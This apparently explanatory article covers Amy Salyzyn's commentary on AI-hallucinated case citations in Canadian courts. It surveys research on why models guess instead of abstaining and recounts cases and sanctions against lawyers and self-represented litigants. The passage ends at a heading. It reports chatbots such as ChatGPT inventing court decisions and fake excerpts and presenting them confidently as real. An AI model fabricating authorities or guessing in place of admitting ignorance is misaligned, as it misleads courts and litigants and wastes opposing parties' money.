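# Amy Salyzyn on AI-Hallucinated Case Citations in Canadian Courts

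## What is a hallucinated citation, and why does Amy Salyzyn think it matters?

A hallucinated citation is a reference, produced by a generative AI tool such as ChatGPT, to a court decision that does not exist. Lawyers and judges also call it a fake case. The problem became public in New York in 2023 and reached Canadian courts within a year. National Magazine, in *The missing defendant in Canada’s fictitious case law crisis*, counted at least 249 fictitious citations in 138 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026.

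Amy Salyzyn, who has followed these cases closely, is an associate professor at the University of Ottawa's Faculty of Law, where she teaches torts, legal ethics and a seminar on AI and the legal profession. The University of Ottawa's *Amy Salyzyn* page says she clerked at the Court of Appeal for Ontario and practised litigation in Toronto before joining the university, and wrote her Yale doctorate on how judges regulate lawyers. She co-wrote the textbook *Understanding Lawyers' Ethics in Canada*. Her chapter *AI and Legal Ethics* (Salyzyn, 2021) covered lawyers' use of AI well over a year before ChatGPT appeared. Most of her commentary on fake cases is in her columns for Slaw, a Canadian online legal magazine. She has written there for more than a decade, and teachers across Canada use the columns in their courses, according to the University of Ottawa's *Professor Amy Salyzyn recognized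 as All Star*.

### How a language model invents a case

Canadian citations follow a rigid form. *Zhang v. Chen*, 2024 BCSC 285, for example, gives the names of the parties, the year, the court (BCSC is the Supreme Court of British Columbia) and the decision's number for that year. In that family case, a judge made a lawyer pay costs personally over two fake cases.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and then continues whatever text a user gives it. The training text contains many citations in a handful of formats, so the model learns the formats well. But no pattern determines which names go with which number, so each pairing is a separate fact. A model that lacks the fact can still fill every part of the citation with something of the right kind. Salyzyn gave much the same explanation in *AI and Legal Ethics 2.0*,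 a Slaw column from about August 2023: the tool can copy citation conventions, but it does not look anything up in a database.

Salyzyn had already asked ChatGPT about judges who use pop culture references in their decisions, for *The ChatGPT Lawyer*, published on Slaw in February 2023. It answered with a case between Gamehaus and Blizzard Entertainment that included an allusion to *Moby Dick*. As far as she could tell, the case did not exist.

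Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) have since given this explanation a firmer theoretical basis in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They prove that after the first stage of training, a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. Where facts follow no pattern, a model can't do that simpler task reliably unless it has learned the particular fact. In their example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. An obscure trial decision seems much like a birthday in this respect. Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests that developers use give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model can score higher by guessing.

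In June 2025, in Slaw's *Straight-Up Made-Up*, Salyzyn described generative AI as a technology that is "guessing which words go best together". Kalai and colleagues qualify this account slightly. They argue that word-by-word prediction is not the root cause, and that different scoring would produce models that abstain more often. The two accounts differ on how far the defect could be repaired, but both lead to the same warning for lawyers who use the technology.

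So far the repair is incomplete. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models passages from American court opinions and asked which of several listed holdings, or legal conclusions, the cited case stood for. Demir removed the right holding from 1,670 of the 5,314 items, which made "none of these" the correct choice. Six text-generating models still picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of those items. They were inexpensive models using little or no extended reasoning, so stronger ones may do better. A new type of model, which returns probabilities instead of prose, picked a wrong holding in only 30 percent, but it also declined to answer 26 percent of the items that included the right holding.

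Newer models don't always hallucinate fewer citations than older ones. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it matched no case or matched a case with a different name. The share of hallucinated citations was about 25 percent for GPT-3.5, fell to 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, and rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, the newest model they tested and now about a year old. The later models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones.

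Salyzyn puts part of the blame on ChatGPT's text box, which looks like the search bar of a legal database. Years of searching have taught people to expect either real results or a notice that there are none, but ChatGPT supplies an answer either way. In her June 2025 Slaw column, she wrote that such tools are best understood as "word-creation machines" and not as devices for retrieving information. Ryan Fritsch of the Law Commission of Ontario had made a similar point at a March 2023 webinar where Salyzyn also spoke. According to Law360, he said that Google "gives me results, not answers", and that a person can weigh results by who wrote them.

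Polished writing also makes false citations harder to spot. Readers of a factum, the written argument that a party files with a Canadian court, are used to treating clumsy prose and missing authorities as signs of poor work. An AI-written factum can have fluent prose and a full set of authorities that are all false. In one Ontario case, the citations included links to CanLII, the free public database of Canadian decisions, but one link was dead and another led to an unrelated case.

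### The first public warning: *Mata v. Avianca*

Hallucinated citations came to public attention through a lawsuit by Roberto Mata, an airline passenger who said a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. The airline argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state court and was unfamiliar with the federal law at issue, so he used ChatGPT for the research. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting document without reading any of the decisions it cited. They filed it on March 1, 2023, six days after Salyzyn published her *Moby Dick* example.

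According to Judge Castel's decision in *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. The judge could not find several of them either, and ordered copies. Schwartz and LoDuca submitted excerpts, which ChatGPT had also fabricated. In one, *Varghese*, a claim over a man's death turns without explanation into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and the opinion cites other decisions that do not exist. Schwartz had searched for the full text of *Varghese* without success. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. He also said that he had taken ChatGPT for "a super search engine", which is the mistake Salyzyn attributes to the text box.

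Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He based his finding of bad faith largely on their conduct after the airline's challenge, and wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" had they admitted the truth promptly. He did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool. Salyzyn recalls that many people expected the publicity to end hallucinated citations, but they continued. Demir cites a public tracker that by October 2026 listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from that year.

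### Precedent, and who polices lawyers

A false citation does more damage in a common law system than it might elsewhere. Canada has such a system, except for private law in Quebec. Judges in a common law system decide disputes partly by following earlier decisions. A ruling from a higher court binds the courts below it, and other rulings may persuade. Anyone who cites a case is therefore telling the judge that the law already contains a certain answer, and telling the other side where to check.

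Courts and law societies both hold lawyers to account for what they file. Courts control the case in front of them. A judge can order one side to pay costs, a contribution to the other side's legal expenses, and can make the lawyer pay them personally. A judge can also punish a lawyer for contempt of court if the lawyer defies or interferes with the court's authority. Law societies, which license lawyers in each province and territory, oversee fitness to practise and can discipline a lawyer whatever the judge has done.

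### The duty of technological competence

The professional rule that Salyzyn applies to AI is older than ChatGPT. On October 19, 2019, the Federation of Law Societies of Canada added commentary on technology to the competence rule in its Model Code, a template that each law society may adopt. Salyzyn had called for such a change for years and reproduced the text in Slaw's *It’s Finally (Sort Of) Here!*. Under the commentary, lawyers should understand and be able to use technology relevant to their practice, and know its benefits and risks. How much a lawyer must know depends on whether the technology is necessary to that kind of practice and reasonably available, with allowance for location and what clients require. The Law Society of Alberta adopted the wording within months and, in *Code of Conduct Changes* (2020), told lawyers that they need not buy the latest and most expensive products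 but must know how to use the ones they have. Ontario's law society also recognises the duty, according to the law firm blog post *The Evolving Duty of Technological Competence* (Hull & Hull, 2026).

Whether this was a new duty is debatable. Another columnist, in Slaw's *Duty of Technical Competence* (2019), called it guidance on the general duty of competence and found it hard to imagine a breach that would not already breach some other rule. Salyzyn partly agrees, since she also thought the text mostly spelled out what existing rules implied. The objection is sound for fake cases, because a lawyer who cites a decision without reading it fails a duty that long predates software. The commentary is useful at an earlier stage, because it requires lawyers to learn what a tool does before relying on it.

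In 2019, it was unclear what lawyers' duty of technological competence required in practice. In *A Taxonomy for Lawyer Technological Competence* (Slaw, 2020), Salyzyn observed that firm answers would come only when law societies issued specific guidance or disciplined someone. In the meantime, she outlined six aspects of competence, from protecting client data to supervising AI tools that take over a lawyer's judgment. After ChatGPT appeared, she worked out in three steps what the duty means for generative AI.

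Lawyers who choose to use AI must know enough to avoid misusing it. How much they need to know depends on the task and the tool. Searching for a winning precedent is much riskier than wording a holiday card, and a general chatbot is riskier than a research tool that links to real decisions.

Refusing to use AI may one day make a lawyer incompetent. Salyzyn compares this to the move from printed law reports to databases. An Alberta judge held in 2010 that "computerized legal research is no longer a matter of choice", and a lawyer who missed an important case today by searching only in print could hardly defend that method. Canadian lawyers also owe their clients efficient service, which is another reason to use a tool once it is reliable. In 2023, Salyzyn saw no compelling argument that competence already required lawyers to use generative AI. *What Does It Mean to Be a Competent Lawyer*,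 a July 2026 Slaw column reprinted by LLRX, still placed that requirement "on the horizon".

Both steps assume that lawyers choose whether to use AI. By early 2024, in *Unavoidable AI?* on Slaw, Salyzyn had come to doubt this. Microsoft had announced a keyboard button for its AI assistant, and CanLII had put AI-generated summaries beside Saskatchewan decisions. Generative AI was appearing in software lawyers already used, and lawyers could not decline some of it. She concluded that every lawyer needs a basic grasp of how it works and its ethical dangers, though not a programmer's skills. Avoiding AI, which had looked like the safe course, therefore no longer spares lawyers from having to understand it.

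### The harms

In June 2025 Salyzyn set out the risks of fake cases. The most immediate is a decision based on false law, which the judge in the Ontario case with the dead link called "an outrageous miscarriage of justice". A slower danger is that if a judge relies on an invented case, later judges may rely on that judge's decision, and the law then develops from something no court decided. Salyzyn knew of no reported decision in which this had happened, and credited careful judges. She was less sure about subtle legal errors, such as a slightly altered legal test. But a reader soon pointed her to an American trial court that had apparently decided a case on invented authorities, and Demir notes that the documented cases now include judges' own orders.

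Fake citations do harm even if every one is caught. Judges spend time on them that a backlogged system cannot spare. People who read about lawyers passing off chatbot work may lose confidence in the profession and may wonder whether they would do better without a lawyer. Castel had named both wasted time and public cynicism in 2023, but the first harm he listed was the money that the opposing party spends on exposing the deception. Salyzyn's list omits this expense, although costs orders exist largely to repay it.

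Castel's list includes nothing like the last harm Salyzyn describes. Lawyers who see a colleague publicly humiliated may decide never to use AI, which she calls "the wrong reaction". This is a harm only if AI has something to offer lawyers. In 2023 she endorsed the advice not to use ChatGPT for legal research, but in the same column she described lawyers using it to tighten drafts, lay out evidence in tables and brainstorm questions for witnesses, where the fake-case problem does not arise.

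Salyzyn has other worries about these tools, including that a developer might use hidden instructions to steer a research product towards some precedents over others. She raises this concern in Slaw's *AI and Legal Ethics 3.0*, but says she is not making an "anti-AI" plea and asks developers for more transparency.

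## What happened to the lawyers who filed fake cases?

In June 2025 Salyzyn published a list in Slaw of the four reported Canadian cases she knew of in which a lawyer had put AI-generated errors before a court. At that point, none of the four lawyers had faced anything worse than an order to pay costs and a lot of bad publicity. One of them has since lost her licence for six months and faces prosecution for criminal contempt of court. Her lies about the fake cases have mattered more in both proceedings than her use of them.

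### *Zhang v. Chen*

The earliest of the four began as a dispute over parenting time. Wei Chen lived in China, and his former wife, Nina Zhang, lived in North Vancouver. Chen wanted a court order allowing their children to visit him in China. His lawyer, Chong Ke, filed a notice of application that relied on only two cases, according to the law firm Fasken (2024). ChatGPT had invented both. In one, a mother had taken a seven-year-old to India for six weeks. In the other, a judge had let a mother take a nine-year-old to China for four weeks to visit her parents and friends. Both suited Chen's argument well. Thompson Rivers University's *TRU alum wins landmark AI case* (2024) gives one citation as *M.M. v. A.M.*, 2019 BCSC 2060, which follows the standard format exactly.

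Zhang's lawyers could not find the cases and asked for copies. Burns (2024) reported in *Generative AI still no substitute for professional expertise, B.C. judge says* that their legal researcher also searched and concluded that the cases did not exist. Ke withdrew the cases before the hearing. She apologised by email and admitted that they were fake, but she had not told the other side as soon as she found out.

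Ke told the court that she had made an "honest mistake" because she did not know the risks of ChatGPT. Justice David Masuhara accepted this, although he was troubled that she had not read the warning about inaccurate output on ChatGPT's website.

Zhang asked for special costs against Ke personally. In British Columbia, these are a higher, punitive level of costs reserved for reprehensible conduct. Masuhara held that citing fake cases "is an abuse of process and is tantamount to making a false statement", and an abuse of process can justify special costs. He still refused to order them, apparently because of Ke's state of mind. A false citation can mislead a court even if the lawyer believes it, but under the earlier decisions Masuhara followed, a judge may order special costs against a lawyer only for a serious abuse of the judicial system or for deliberate dishonesty or malice. Negligence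 is not enough, and he found that Ke had not meant to deceive anyone.

He also thought that the two cases had "no chance" of going undetected, because Ke would have had to give the court a book of authorities, a bound set of the decisions she was citing. This part of his reasoning is less convincing, because the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* responded to a request for copies by submitting more material that ChatGPT had made up.

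Ke still had to pay for the extra work she had caused. The Prince George Citizen reported that this meant court costs for four half-days. Masuhara also gave her 30 days to review all her files in that court and report on them. If she found any citation or case summary from a generative AI tool, she had to tell the judge and the opposing parties immediately.

The Law Society of British Columbia confirmed that it was investigating Ke, but it does not seem to have disciplined her by July 2026. That month, *Lawyer receives 6-month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence* (Thiele, 2026) described another lawyer's case as the first in Canada in which anyone was disciplined for misusing AI before a court.

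Lorne MacLean, one of Zhang's lawyers, said in comments on the ruling that law societies and courts should adopt three changes from Salyzyn's paper *AI and Legal Ethics*. One closely resembles the 2019 commentary on technological competence. The others would require lawyers to make reasonable efforts to keep client information from leaking, and to take reasonable steps to ensure that their tools were consistent with their ethical duties. MacLean also proposed that lawyers tell the court which parts of a document AI had helped to create and undertake that a person had verified all of it. Salyzyn's proposed rule about tools is the most relevant to Ke's mistake. Masuhara found that Ke had used a tool "not fit for her purposes", and reading the website's warning might have alerted her to this.

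### A specialist tool and a criminal trial

Unlike Ke, who had used a general chatbot, the lawyer in *Hussein v. Canada* used Visto.ai, a research tool made for Canadian immigration and refugee lawyers. He had asked the Federal Court to admit new evidence and give him more time to file his clients' record. The court could not find some of his authorities and directed him to produce a book of them. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, he admitted using the tool only after the last of several such directions, and said he had not checked its citations. The tool had supplied two cases that did not exist, an invented legal test and a real case that had nothing to do with the issue.

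The Federal Court requires lawyers to declare when they have used AI to prepare a document, and this lawyer had not done so. Associate Judge Catharine Moore called generative AI a "perfectly valid tool" but objected that he had stayed silent about using it through four directions from the court. Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators* quotes her as saying that this "amounts to an attempt to mislead the Court". In June 2025 she ordered him to pay $100 in costs personally.

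*R. v. Chand* was a criminal trial in Ontario. Excerpts from the ruling appear in the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Cases Involving Improper Use of AI in Court Proceedings*. One case in the defence's written submissions appeared to be fictitious. Several citations led to unrelated civil cases, and other cases were real but did not support the points they were cited for. The judge did not find that AI was responsible, and left discussion of how the lawyer had prepared the submissions for the end of the trial.

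In the meantime, the judge ordered the lawyer to write new submissions personally. Every citation had to point to a specific paragraph and include a working link, and he could not use generative AI for the research, even inside commercial legal software. The judge was concerned for Chand, the accused, who was "entitled to the benefit of full submissions", which a costs order against the lawyer would not have provided.

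### *Ko v. Li*

*Ko v. Li* was a civil dispute over an estate, although Salyzyn's column calls it a criminal law matter. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice's 2026 decision in *Ko v. Li* lists the estate's trustees as respondents and has a civil file number. The case took on a criminal side only later, when the court began to pursue the lawyer.

Jisuh Lee, a Toronto lawyer who practised alone, had a clean record over 30 years. Mach (2026), in *'Out of character'*, reports that the Korean Canadian Women's Association had referred the client, who had little money, to her. The case began as a family matter paid for by Legal Aid. When the client's husband died, it turned into a complex estate dispute, Legal Aid withdrew funding, and Lee kept working for free. She was short of time when she prepared the factum, and she filed it at the last possible minute.

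The factum linked to four cases, three of which did not exist. In the fourth, the court had reached the opposite conclusion from the one Lee gave. She relied on two of the suspect cases in oral argument. Justice Frederick Myers tried her links, searched CanLII and found nothing. When he asked whether she had used ChatGPT to write the factum, she said no. She added that she did not know whether anyone in her office had, but that "we do not normally use ChatGPT".

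After a few days without a correction, Myers issued a show-cause order on May 6, 2025, requiring Lee to explain why he should not hold her in contempt. She replied by letter that her staff had used ChatGPT without her knowledge. According to the lawyer and commentator Sookman (2025), she also removed the fake cases from the factum and undertook to complete at least six hours of training in ethics and technology. At a conference with the judge, she said that a law student had written the document.

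Myers accepted her apology. He held that she had already "purged" any contempt and withdrew the order on the condition that she complete the training and not bill her client for the research, the factum or the hearing. The billing condition probably cost her little, since she was working unpaid.

But there was no law student. Lee's last one had worked for her in the summer of 2024, and she had been without an associate since 2020. When an investigator from the Law Society of Ontario asked who had used ChatGPT, Lee refused to say until the investigator reminded her that the law required an answer. She then admitted that she had written the factum alone. On September 30, 2025, she admitted this to Myers in a letter, blaming fear and "sheer embarrassment". He had not asked for the letter, but she sent it only after the regulator had pressed her.

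Myers began a second contempt proceeding on October 6 over Jisuh Lee's false statements, and in December he referred it to Ontario's attorney general. Escott (2025) writes in *From hallucination to indictment* that the reason was "a deliberate, calculated lie", not merely the invented case law. In January 2026, with the lawyers' agreement, Myers renamed the proceeding *His Majesty the King v. Jisuh Lee* to reflect its criminal nature. It had not concluded by late July 2026.

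The Law Society Tribunal, which hears misconduct cases against Ontario lawyers, imposed the first penalty on July 16, 2026, suspending Lee for six months and ordering her to pay the law society $10,000. Salyzyn agreed that this seemed to be the first such suspension in Canada, according to Law Times' *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer’s license after finding she lied*. In the same article, Tom Macintosh Zheng, a lawyer whose website Courtready tracks these cases, warned against concluding that misusing AI "equals six months of suspension", because the tribunal had not yet published its reasons and might have been punishing dishonesty.

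The tribunal said in its reasons that using AI to help prepare court documents is not misconduct in itself. It was "concerned" that Lee had recklessly relied on cases that did not exist, but "extremely troubled" by her lies. She had knowingly deceived the court three times within two weeks and then misled the regulator.

The suspension is a poor guide to what a careless but honest lawyer should expect, because Lee lied, and because Lee and the law society had agreed on the penalty in advance. The tribunal accepted it after finding that six months would not bring the administration of justice into disrepute, which is a lower standard than finding that six months was the best penalty.

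### Work by staff and contractors

When Myers dropped the first contempt proceeding, he still believed that someone else had drafted Lee's factum, but he held Lee responsible for it. Cozen O'Connor's *Another Important Beware-AI Case for Lawyers* quotes him as writing that "the proverbial buck stops with counsel". As he then understood the facts, Lee could delegate the drafting, and the drafter could use AI, but Lee was wrong to sign and use the factum without making sure that the cases were authentic.

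Salyzyn agrees that lawyers are responsible for the contents of any document they file, whoever wrote it, and says there is "no doubt" about this. Her column said that in some existing cases, staff or contractors had misused AI without the lawyer's knowledge. Lee's case appeared to be one of these when she wrote the column, but it turned out not to be.

Three months later, the Alberta Court of Appeal considered a case of actual outsourcing in *Reddy v. Saroya*. A lawyer had hired someone else to draft a factum, and it cited cases that did not exist. The court let him file a corrected version, and the other side filed an additional factum in response. The court held that the lawyer whose name is on a document "bears ultimate responsibility" for its form and contents. It also said that lawyers must plan time to check citations produced by a language model, especially in busy periods. Under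 that requirement, Lee's explanation that she was rushed would have failed.

The Alberta court, which had published a notice about AI in October 2023, warned that people who ignored the notice "should not expect leniency". It said that judges could strike out submissions, order costs, impose a penalty, begin contempt proceedings or refer a lawyer to the law society. In 2026 it ordered $17,550 in costs. Zheng says in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) that this was the largest such sum from a Canadian court at the time.

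Salyzyn thinks firms can prevent some of this. They should have policies that tell staff whether and when they may use AI, and their contracts with outside researchers should require disclosure of AI use or perhaps forbid it. These steps would help a lawyer like the one in *Reddy* much more than someone like Lee, who had no staff to instruct.

### Why some consequences were worse than others

Two Federal Court immigration cases from late 2025 show how a lawyer's response can affect the penalty. In *Turgut v. Canada*, the judge found non-existent cases in a lawyer's written argument. The lawyer took full responsibility and received no penalty, only a warning that the court might be less forgiving next time. In *Yuehong v. Canada*, the judge said the lawyer could simply have admitted and corrected her errors. Instead, she accused the opposing lawyer of professional misconduct and kept doing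 so after the hearing. She had to pay $500 personally.

Correcting the mistake before the hearing also helps. Ke withdrew her fake cases in time and never argued them. When Myers ordered Lee to show cause, he mentioned that she had argued hers in open court and then said nothing for days.

But the amounts lawyers paid don't follow the same pattern. The lawyer in *Hussein* concealed his use of AI through four court directions and paid $100, far less than the sum in *Reddy*. Costs mainly repay the other side's expense, so an honest mistake can lead to a larger award than a dishonest one. The Federal Court also orders costs in immigration cases only for "special reasons", which probably helps explain the small sums there. It has been harsher outside immigration. *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing* (Singh, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the court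 ordered a national Indigenous fisheries organisation and its in-house lawyer to pay solicitor-client costs, which cover most or all of the other side's legal bill.

Lawyers who admit the error are also not guaranteed a mild result. Shahryar Mazaheri, an Ontario lawyer whose licence was already suspended, used the chatbot Grok to prepare his challenge to that suspension. Salyzyn called it the first reported Canadian instance of a lawyer submitting "problematic AI-generated materials" in a disciplinary hearing (Carolino, 2026, *Lawyer admits to using AI, insufficiently verifying output*). Mazaheri admitted that he had not verified the output and took responsibility, but he also accused the panel of bias, partly because of how it had responded to his use of AI. In June 2026 the tribunal ordered him to pay $31,150, a Canadian record according to Zheng, so that he would "bear the full costs of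 his actions".

Candour therefore affects the size of a costs order less than it affects whether a judge or regulator treats the lawyer as dishonest, which matters more to a career. Ke and the lawyer in *Turgut* were careless, and neither faced a contempt proceeding. Lee escaped her first contempt proceeding because Myers believed her, and she now faces a second because she had lied to him.

### Sloppiness and deterrence

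Salyzyn wrote in June 2025 that "the root problem is sloppiness, not malfeasance", and saw no sign that any of the four lawyers had included fake cases on purpose. The later findings against Lee support her on this point, because the tribunal accepted that Lee did not know the cases were fake when she first appeared in court. But sloppiness explains only how the cases got into the documents. When Salyzyn wrote, Moore had already found an attempt to mislead in *Hussein*, and Lee's deception went much further. By December 2025, in Slaw's *Legal Ethics* (2025), Salyzyn herself was pointing to Lee's dishonesty and naming the contempt case as one to watch.

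Training and office policies can reduce careless filing, but a lawyer who discovers a fake case in her own factum needs a reason to admit it.

Salyzyn also urges judges to publish and publicise written reasons when they come across AI-generated errors. She expects lawyers to take more care if they see colleagues suffer serious consequences. In her December column, she used an international database to show that reported Canadian cases involving lawyers had risen from one in 2024 to ten in 2025. Zheng expects the problem to get worse even if penalties increase.

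This doesn't prove that publicity fails. Lawyers' use of AI was probably growing too, and no one can count the fake cases that publicity prevented. Salyzyn expected the numbers to keep climbing for some time. Lee's account is more specific evidence. She told the law society that she had not known hallucinations existed until Myers questioned her, more than a year after *Zhang v. Chen* had been national news. Her record of false explanations makes her account less credible, but the tribunal accepted that she had little or no experience with ChatGPT. If she was telling the truth, she had missed all the published warnings.

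Publicity has also reduced some formal penalties. Masuhara counted the bad press Ke had received as a reason not to order special costs, and Myers took Lee's notoriety into account when he dropped the first contempt proceeding. The prospect of public shame may also encourage lawyers who have already made the mistake to cover it up, as Lee's explanation suggests. Salyzyn's column does not consider this possibility. It is a reason for judges to publish rulings like *Turgut*, in which a lawyer who accepted responsibility went unpunished, but not a good reason to keep fake-citation cases quiet.

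## How often do people without lawyers file fake cases, and how should courts respond?

People without lawyers account for about four in five of the Canadian decisions that mention fake cases. Law societies don't regulate these self-represented litigants, many of whom use chatbots because they can't afford a lawyer. Salyzyn wrote about them in *Generative AI and Self-Represented Litigants in Canada*, published in Slaw in August 2025, two months after her column on lawyers.

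### Seventeen decisions

With help from a law student, Wade Radmore, Salyzyn searched for decisions in which a Canadian court or tribunal (a body outside the courts that decides particular kinds of dispute) commented on faulty legal authorities that a self-represented litigant had apparently taken from generative AI. She left out lawyers' cases, decisions that discussed AI only in general terms, and those in which a litigant had used it solely for evidence. She found 17 decisions up to August 15, 2025, and 11 of them came from the three months before that date.

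Salyzyn did not publish her search terms, so no one can repeat the search exactly. Eight of the 17 decisions came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles matters such as disputes between condominium owners and condominium corporations, perhaps only because its members are more willing than others to write about fake cases.

She called the 17 "the tip of the iceberg". A judge or tribunal member who spots a fake case may never publish a decision about it. Other fake cases go unnoticed, particularly if the adjudicator decides the dispute without relying on them. Real cases cited for the wrong point are even harder to catch. Some courts require litigants to declare their use of AI, but a court has no reliable way to tell who used it without declaring it unless something goes wrong.

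### Why the counts differ

In her year-end column in Slaw, Salyzyn reported that Canadian cases of AI-hallucinated citations involving self-represented litigants rose from three in 2024 to 36 in 2025, while those involving lawyers rose from one to ten. She used an international database, as it stood in December 2025, run by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris.

Tom Macintosh Zheng (2026) found more in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, with seven decisions in 2024 and 80 in 2025 across both lawyers and self-represented litigants. By mid-June 2026 he had raised the 2025 figure to 87 and found another 74 from 2026, according to Law Times. Self-represented litigants were responsible for 81 percent of the total. In mid-November the lawyer Jason Ward wrote in CBA National's *Courts have an AI problem. The solution is more and better AI* (2026) that the count was "approaching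 300".

The two databases count different things. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material hallucinated by AI. He also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to cover fake citations that AI did not cause. Macintosh Zheng searches published decisions for the language judges use when they cannot find a case, and counts a decision even if no one established where the citation came from. Of the 111 decisions he had found by March 10, 2026, courts had found or presumed AI use in 82 and left the source open in 29.

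Charlotin's database is also broader because it includes AI errors other than fake cases. It lists *Chen v. The Owners, Strata Plan LMS3094*, a condominium dispute from May 2026, because of an invented legal rule. Macintosh Zheng puts *Chen* in a separate group of 28 decisions on other kinds of AI misuse, which he describes in Slaw's *Beyond Fake Cases*.

Each count also depends on when it was made. Macintosh Zheng was still finding decisions from 2025 well into 2026, and Charlotin's Canadian list also grew quickly. *Body of court rulings on AI-hallucinated materials offer few new insights* (Mach, 2026) reports that by late May 2026 Charlotin's list held at least 150 decisions issued after *Zhang v. Chen*. That is close to Macintosh Zheng's June total of 168, but the two counts are not independent, because Charlotin credits Macintosh Zheng's website, Courtready, as the source of several recent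 Canadian entries.

Both databases show a steep rise, but neither can show what share of AI-assisted filings contain fake cases, because no one knows how many filings are AI-assisted. The best available clue is an intake survey by the National Self-Represented Litigants Project, a support organisation. Mach (2026) reported in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* that, by June 2026, 51.4 percent of respondents had said they used AI for their cases. Those respondents had sought help, so they may not be typical. The organisation's director, Jennifer Leitch, also suspects that some people use AI without realising it.

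The 81 percent figure does not show that self-represented litigants are four times as careless as lawyers, because a great many people go to court without a lawyer. Statistics Canada found that in 65 percent of the family cases active in 2024 and 2025, at least one party had no lawyer at some point. A mistake made in an institution with lawyers also "usually dies on a desk", as Ward puts it, because lawyers have more chances to catch it before anyone outside the office sees it.

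### From no penalty to $15,000

Robert and Michelle Geismayr bought a condominium unit in British Columbia whose previous owner had added a loft without permission. They asked the Civil Resolution Tribunal to make the condominium corporation approve the loft, and cited ten cases in which courts had supposedly stopped such corporations from forcing owners to remove alterations. According to the tribunal's decision, *Geismayr v. The Owners, Strata Plan KAS 1970* (2025), nine of the ten cases did not exist. The tenth had the name of a real case that had nothing to do with unauthorised alterations. The couple had listed their source as a "Conversation with Copilot", Microsoft's chatbot.

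The tribunal member, Peter Mennie, wrote that the law was "very different than what Copilot reported". Earlier tribunal decisions held that owners cannot reasonably expect approval after the fact, and the Geismayrs knew before they bought the unit that the corporation had refused approval. Mennie dismissed their claim for those reasons and imposed no penalty for the fake cases. Copilot may still have harmed them, since people who think ten courts have sided with owners like them have little reason to drop a weak claim.

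In *Halton v. Rewa*, Nicolas Rewa was defending a civil lawsuit by the Regional Municipality of Halton, in Ontario, and brought a motion about the documents Halton had to produce. His factum relied on cases that did not exist. He had done this before and been warned by the court, according to the law firm Torkin Manes' *Fake Law, Real Trouble*. He admitted using AI and said that he could not afford a lawyer. But Halton's lawyers had explained what was wrong with each citation well before the hearing, and he had corrected nothing. Justice Ria Tzimas saw a "let's see if I get caught" attitude. In August 2025 she adjourned the motion, ordered him to pay costs and gave him until September 30 to bring it again.

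In the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Halton (Regional Municipality) v. Rewa et al* (2026), Justice Tzimas ordered Rewa to pay $15,000 in costs. Halton had asked for about $24,590, and Rewa had suggested about $1,100. When Rewa criticised the time Halton's lawyers had spent checking his citations, he showed that he knew CanLII well. This hurt his position because he had earlier claimed not to know about AI's flaws, yet he knew a free way to check its output. About $7,000 of the costs covered the 16 to 18 hours that Tzimas thought it took to expose the false authorities. The other $8,000 covered the rest of Halton's response, which was wasted when Rewa abandoned the motion. Rewa never used his second chance, which could probably have halved the bill.

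Appeal courts have ordered smaller sums. Ward describes a mother who went through three lawyers in more than five years of litigation over her daughter, then argued her own appeal in Alberta using three fake cases. The court ordered her to pay $500 after she told it the cases came from an AI tool. In August 2026 the Quebec Court of Appeal ordered a divorced man to pay his former wife $1,000 over four fake cases. The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026) reported that a lawyer he consulted had told him the cases did not exist, and that he filed his arguments without removing them. Although he knowingly misled the court, he was ordered to pay only $500 more than the Alberta mother, who had admitted her mistake.

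Rewa's bill is not far below the $17,550 in *Reddy v. Saroya* and far above the $100 that the lawyer in *Hussein* paid. Self-represented litigants have no law licence to lose, and the worse risk for them is to the case itself. Mach (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI* that the court dismissed the man's appeal as "fundamentally tainted" by his conduct after he blamed AI for misleading filings. The Federal Court struck another litigant's written argument from the record in May 2026. In *R. v. Chand*, by contrast, the judge protected the accused from his lawyer's mistakes by ordering new submissions.

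### Chatbot answers as evidence

Salyzyn also found litigants offering a chatbot's answers as evidence. In *Westcore Industries Ltd. v. Le*, a party wanted the Civil Resolution Tribunal to accept ChatGPT's opinion on testing water lines and installing laundry boxes. The tribunal can accept evidence that a court would refuse, but its rules require expert evidence to come from a person. The adjudicator held that "ChatGPT does not meet the requirements".

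Macintosh Zheng has since collected stranger examples. In one, a litigant asked a chatbot how to tell that a horse needs dental work, had it summarise a clinic's veterinary records, and submitted the output as proof. He points out that there is "no CanLII for facts", so telling people to check CanLII does not help here.

Since February 1, 2026, the Civil Resolution Tribunal has prohibited fabricated evidence, including evidence that an AI tool created or altered. Macintosh Zheng would go further and give AI-generated evidence no weight until the party offering it shows where it came from and why it is reliable. His proposal suits cases like *Westcore* better than the tribunal's ban does, because a person who openly offers a chatbot's opinion has not necessarily fabricated anything. He concedes that it would not stop someone who hides the source.

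### Salyzyn's remedies

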